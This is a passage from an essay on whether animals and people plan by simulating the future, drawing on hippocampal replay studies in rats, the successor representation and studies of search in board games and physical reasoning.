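The sequences lasted about a tenth of a second on average. Before a trip home, they tended to start where the rat was and end at the home well, and they matched the path the rat was about to take much better than the path it had just taken. This was also true in the first 19 rounds, so the cells weren't just repeating an earlier run. The direction the rat was facing didn't explain the match either. The home well featured less in the sequences when the rat was about to go somewhere else.

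This is close to what Craik meant by trying out an action on a small-scale model, but it falls short of search, which would compare several paths to the goal. A rat that has already decided to go home might activate a single route as it gets ready.

People show similar activity when they deliberate. *Learning to select computations in recurrent neural circuits* describes an experiment in which people learned a loop of nine objects and then received offers such as "start at the taxi, collect animals, stop at something red". An offer was worth two points for each animal on the way, minus one for each other object. In people whose choices a model-based strategy explained best, brain activity before the decision reflected a step-by-step passage along the loop. The task requires people to add up the points along the way, so simulation is an obvious method.

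### Does replay choose, or does it train?

Replay could also improve behaviour without taking part in the decision. On this competing theory, each replayed step updates a stored value, much as background planning does in machines, and the brain should replay the steps whose updates would bring the most extra reward. That depends on two quantities:

benefit of replaying a step = gain × need

The gain is how much more reward the animal would collect per visit to a place because the update improved its choice there. The need is how many times it can expect to visit, with later visits counting for less. An update that adds 0.5 reward per visit at a junction with four expected visits has a benefit of 0.5 × 4 = 2. An update that adds 2 per visit at a junction with 0.5 expected visits has a benefit of 1, so the first junction has priority.

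The theory explains why replay runs in both directions. Need is greatest just ahead of an animal about to leave, which favours forward sequences. After an unexpected reward, gain is greatest just behind the animal, because the steps that led there proved worth repeating, and the update then spreads backwards. When Kamran Diba and György Buzsáki recorded rats on a straight track in 2007, 841 of 887 forward sequences came before a run and 395 of 464 backward ones came at the end of a run. *Exploring replay* revises the theory so that the brain assesses whole sequences of updates instead of stringing together the best single steps. The difference matters when a path alternates between good and bad places.

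Other evidence also favours the idea that replay is for training rather than choosing. *The hippocampus as a generative model* cites a study that compared replay with rats' past and future behaviour. The content of replay was unrelated to the rat's next choice, and favoured places that had brought reward before and places the rat hadn't visited recently. In *Post-learning replay of hippocampal-striatal activity is biased by reward-prediction signals*, a learning model predicted six rats' choices better when it replayed experiences between sessions and favoured those with surprising rewards. Adding random replay, or replay that favoured large rewards, brought no such improvement.

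Replay that doesn't match the next choice could still be planning. Rats replay a path to a place where they have received a shock and then avoid that place, as a planner would if it imagined an option and rejected it. Planning less easily explains why rats prefer to replay places they have neglected. This preference suggests a third use for replay, to keep old memories from fading. *A unifying account of replay as context-driven memory reactivation* reproduces many of the findings with a model of memory alone, in which replay strengthens and reorganises memories and isn't aimed at better choices.

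The same brain may use replay in several ways. In *Distinct replay signatures for prospective decision-making and memory preservation*, Wimmer, Liu and colleagues (2023) found that people replayed possible future paths more strongly before a choice when planning was more beneficial. After people had learned the result, replay favoured paths they had recently visited less often. In *Long‐Term Memory Updating Parallels Altered Awake and Sleep Hippocampal Replays*, rats had to learn that the larger reward had moved. Replay predicted their later choices around the time they began to revise their preference, but not on a day when they failed to revise it.

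The two main explanations of replay differ on whether rats search when they act. If replay compares routes just before a choice, they sometimes do. If it trains stored values, they simulate but then act from habit, as Dreamer does. Under both explanations, rats have some kind of world model, at least where they replay routes they have never run as a whole.

### A network that decides when to think

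*A recurrent network model of planning explains hippocampal replay and human behavior* (Jensen, Hennequin and Mattar, 2024) proposes a way to combine the two explanations. Jensen and colleagues trained a network to find its way around small mazes. At each point, it could take a step or imagine a path of up to eight steps. A real step took 400 milliseconds of a 20-second round, and an imagined path took 120, so imagining a path saved time only if it shortened the route by more than 0.3 of a step on average. The network learned to imagine paths mostly at the start of a trip and far from the goal. It earned less reward when the researchers stopped it from imagining paths or shuffled the times at which it did.

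The network became more likely to take the first step of an imagined path if that path reached the goal, and less likely if it missed. The change came from the network's ongoing activity while its connections stayed fixed, so replay could improve a policy quickly enough to help with the current decision.

Jensen and colleagues compared the network with 94 people in the same mazes. People also thought longer at the start of a trip and when far from the goal. The correlation between their thinking time and the network's tendency to imagine a path was 0.19, which accounts for less than 4 percent of the variation, and it fell to 0.07 after allowing for distance to the goal. Distance alone correlated more strongly with thinking time, at 0.27. So the network only roughly predicts when people think, and the comparison gives little evidence about what they are thinking.

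In recordings from rats in a maze whose walls changed, replayed paths went through walls less often than chance would predict. The rats were more likely to take the first step of a replayed path if that path had reached home, but this pattern was absent on trips when they couldn't know where the reward was. When a rat replayed several paths before setting off, the later ones were also more likely to reach home. We would expect this if each replay improved the policy that generated the next, but it could also happen if rats tend to stop once a replay succeeds. Jensen and colleagues couldn't rule this out, and nobody had changed a replay to see whether the rat would then go a different way.

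### What happens when the goal signal weakens

Golipour, Mozaffarilegha and colleagues came closer to such an experiment in *Prefrontal–thalamic goal states organize spatially aligned hippocampal maps* (2026). Their rats ran back and forth along a track with ten wells, visiting both ends and a middle well that the researchers changed from time to time. Before a rat set off for the middle well, its place cells fired in a sequence that traced the track up to that well and mostly stopped there. When the researchers changed the well, the sequences shifted towards the new one.

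The researchers then used light to silence neurons in the nucleus reuniens, a relay between the prefrontal cortex and the hippocampus. Sequences were as frequent as before, but their bias towards the middle well weakened and they no longer measurably followed its changes. The rats chose correctly 86.5 percent of the time with the light and 89.5 percent without it, a difference well within chance. Golipour and colleagues also cite earlier work in which rats with damage to the hippocampus learned and performed normally on this track.

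So the sequences that look most like planning aren't necessary for this task. *Execution of new trajectories toward a stable goal without a functional hippocampus* extends this finding to new routes, as long as the goal stays in the same place. Golipour and colleagues suggest that the sequences support simulation in more complex places, which is plausible, since a track with ten wells in a row requires little planning. Pfeiffer and Foster's arena, which has 36 wells and a new home well each day, would be a better place to try the experiment.

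Choosing which sequences to disturb is also harder than it seemed. Researchers usually find replay by looking for ripples, brief bursts of fast oscillation that accompany most replay sequences, and they have tested what replay does by interrupting the ripples. Widloski and Foster (2025), in *Replay without sharp wave ripples in a spatial memory task*, report that replay can occur without ripples, which mark only a subset of replays linked to learning or novelty. An experiment that interrupts only ripples may therefore miss the replays that matter for an immediate choice.

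### Between habit and simulation

Animals could also look ahead without simulating anything. Peter Dayan described a method in 1993 that stores, for each state, how often the agent can expect to visit every other state. He called it the successor representation:

M(s, s′) = E[1(s₀ = s′) + γ × 1(s₁ = s′) + γ² × 1(s₂ = s′) + … | s₀ = s]

Here 1(…) equals 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 if it isn't, and γ is the discount factor. M(s, s′) is therefore the expected number of visits to s′ after starting in s, with later visits counting for less. If R(s′) is the reward in s′, the value of s is:

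V(s) = Σ(s′) M(s, s′) × R(s′)

Suppose a rat always runs from its nest through a tunnel to a food store, where the trip ends. If γ is 0.9, the expected visits from the nest are 1 to the nest, 0.9 to the tunnel and 0.81 to the store. With a reward of 10 in the store and none elsewhere, the nest is worth 0.81 × 10 = 8.1.

Now a researcher puts the rat directly in the store, where it finds a reward of only 2. The rat replaces 10 with 2, and the value of the nest drops to 1.62 without another run. In a different test, the reward stays at 10, but the researcher blocks the far end of the tunnel and puts the rat in the tunnel. The rat learns that the tunnel no longer leads to the store. But its stored number for the nest, 0.81 visits to the store, changes only when it next runs from the nest into the tunnel.

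| What the rat stores | Value of the nest after the food shrinks | Value of the nest after the tunnel closes |
|---|---|---|
| One value per state (model-free) | 8.1 | 8.1 |
| Expected visits (successor representation) | 1.62 | 8.1 |
| Each step and its result (model-based) | 1.62 | 0 |
| Correct value | 1.62 | 0 |

An agent that uses the successor representation thus adapts immediately when rewards change but slowly when routes change. The representation predicts future visits to each place, so it may count as a world model in a broad sense, but it stores those predictions as totals, and the agent doesn't have to simulate each step. The totals also depend on the agent's habits, because a rat that never takes a side passage expects no visits to the places beyond it.

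The classic evidence for foresight is weaker because stored expected visits could also explain it. A rat that wandered through Tolman's maze could have stored expected visits, so finding food would immediately make the places near it more valuable. A rat at Adams and Dickinson's lever could have multiplied the expected visits to the food by the food's new, lower value. Even in the two-step task, the transition probabilities of 70 and 30 percent never change, so an agent that stores them as expected visits will switch after a rare win, just as a planner would. In 2017, Kimberly Stachenfeld and colleagues proposed that place cells encode a map of expected future visits.

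Ida Momennejad and colleagues tested people for this in 2017, with a design like the one in the table. People learned two sequences of pictures, one ending in a large reward and the other in a small one. They then saw only the later part of each sequence. In one condition the two rewards had been swapped, and in the other the middle pictures now led to the opposite endings. Either change made the starting picture that had been worse the better choice. When people chose between the starting pictures, they adjusted more fully to swapped rewards than to swapped routes.

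A planner should do equally well in both conditions, while an agent that relied only on the successor representation shouldn't adjust to swapped routes at all. People did adjust to them, but less well than in the other condition. Momennejad and colleagues concluded that people combine stored expectations with some planning, or update the expectations by replaying what they have learned. Much of what looks like simulating the future may therefore be recalling stored expectations about it.

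### How far ahead people look

Researchers can use games to study how far ahead people search when they do search. Bas van Opheusden and colleagues (2023) used a game in which two players try to get four pieces in a row on a four-by-nine board. They built a program that scores positions by simple features, such as three pieces in a row with room for a fourth, and sometimes overlooks a feature. It explores the most promising sequences of moves first and drops those that look bad. They adjusted the program to predict each person's moves, then used it to estimate how far ahead that person looked. Stronger players looked further, and people looked further as they gained experience, both in the laboratory and in a very large set of games from a mobile app.

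This seems to conflict with older work on chess. Adriaan de Groot, who asked players to think aloud in the 1930s and 1940s, found that grandmasters searched little deeper than weaker experts and differed mainly in noticing better moves. Both results may be right, because de Groot's weaker players were already very good, while many of the players van Opheusden and colleagues studied were beginners. The depth in the newer study is also an estimate, which relies on the program fairly describing how people play.

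People search selectively when they plan, which sometimes leads them to worse choices. Quentin Huys and colleagues reported in 2012 that people planning a series of moves tended to stop considering any sequence that began with a large loss, even if a larger gain came later. AIXI would follow every such sequence to the end. These studies support the claim that simulation is useful, since people who looked further ahead played better, but they also show that people examine only a small part of the possible future.

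### Simulating a falling tower

People also seem to simulate when they have nothing to choose. Peter Battaglia, Jessica Hamrick and Joshua Tenenbaum proposed in 2013 that people understand physical scenes with something like the physics software in a video game. They showed people pictures of block towers and asked whether each would fall. Their program started with a best estimate of the blocks' positions, added random error because nobody sees positions exactly, simulated what would happen, and repeated this several times. If the tower fell in eight runs out of ten, the program gave it a high probability of falling.

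The program's answers closely matched people's, including some of their mistakes. For example, a perfectly balanced tower can look as if it is about to topple. It stays up in a simulation that uses exact positions, but a small error in one block's position brings it down, so the program, like people, wrongly predicts that it will fall.

Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus replied that simulation explains only a small part of physical reasoning. If someone carries a sealed bottle of water across town, you know the water will still be in it. You only need a rule about closed containers to work this out, while a simulation can't start without details such as the shape of the bottle, the route, and how the water sloshed about.

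People also make errors that are hard to explain by simulation. In a 1980 experiment, Michael McCloskey and colleagues asked students to draw the path of a ball as it leaves a curved tube. Many drew it continuing to curve, though it goes straight. Random errors in the ball's simulated position wouldn't produce this mistake, because the physics in each run would still send the ball off in a straight line. Supporters of simulation can reply that the mind's physics engine takes shortcuts, as game software does to save time. But if they can choose the shortcuts after seeing the errors, their theory can explain any result.

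Davis and Marcus don't deny that people sometimes simulate. Battaglia and colleagues' towers are a good example, since there is no simple rule for telling whether ten irregular blocks will stand. But the bottle is a good case against the identity claim, because someone who knows at once that the water is still there has understood something about the world, and predicted it correctly, without simulating how it happened.
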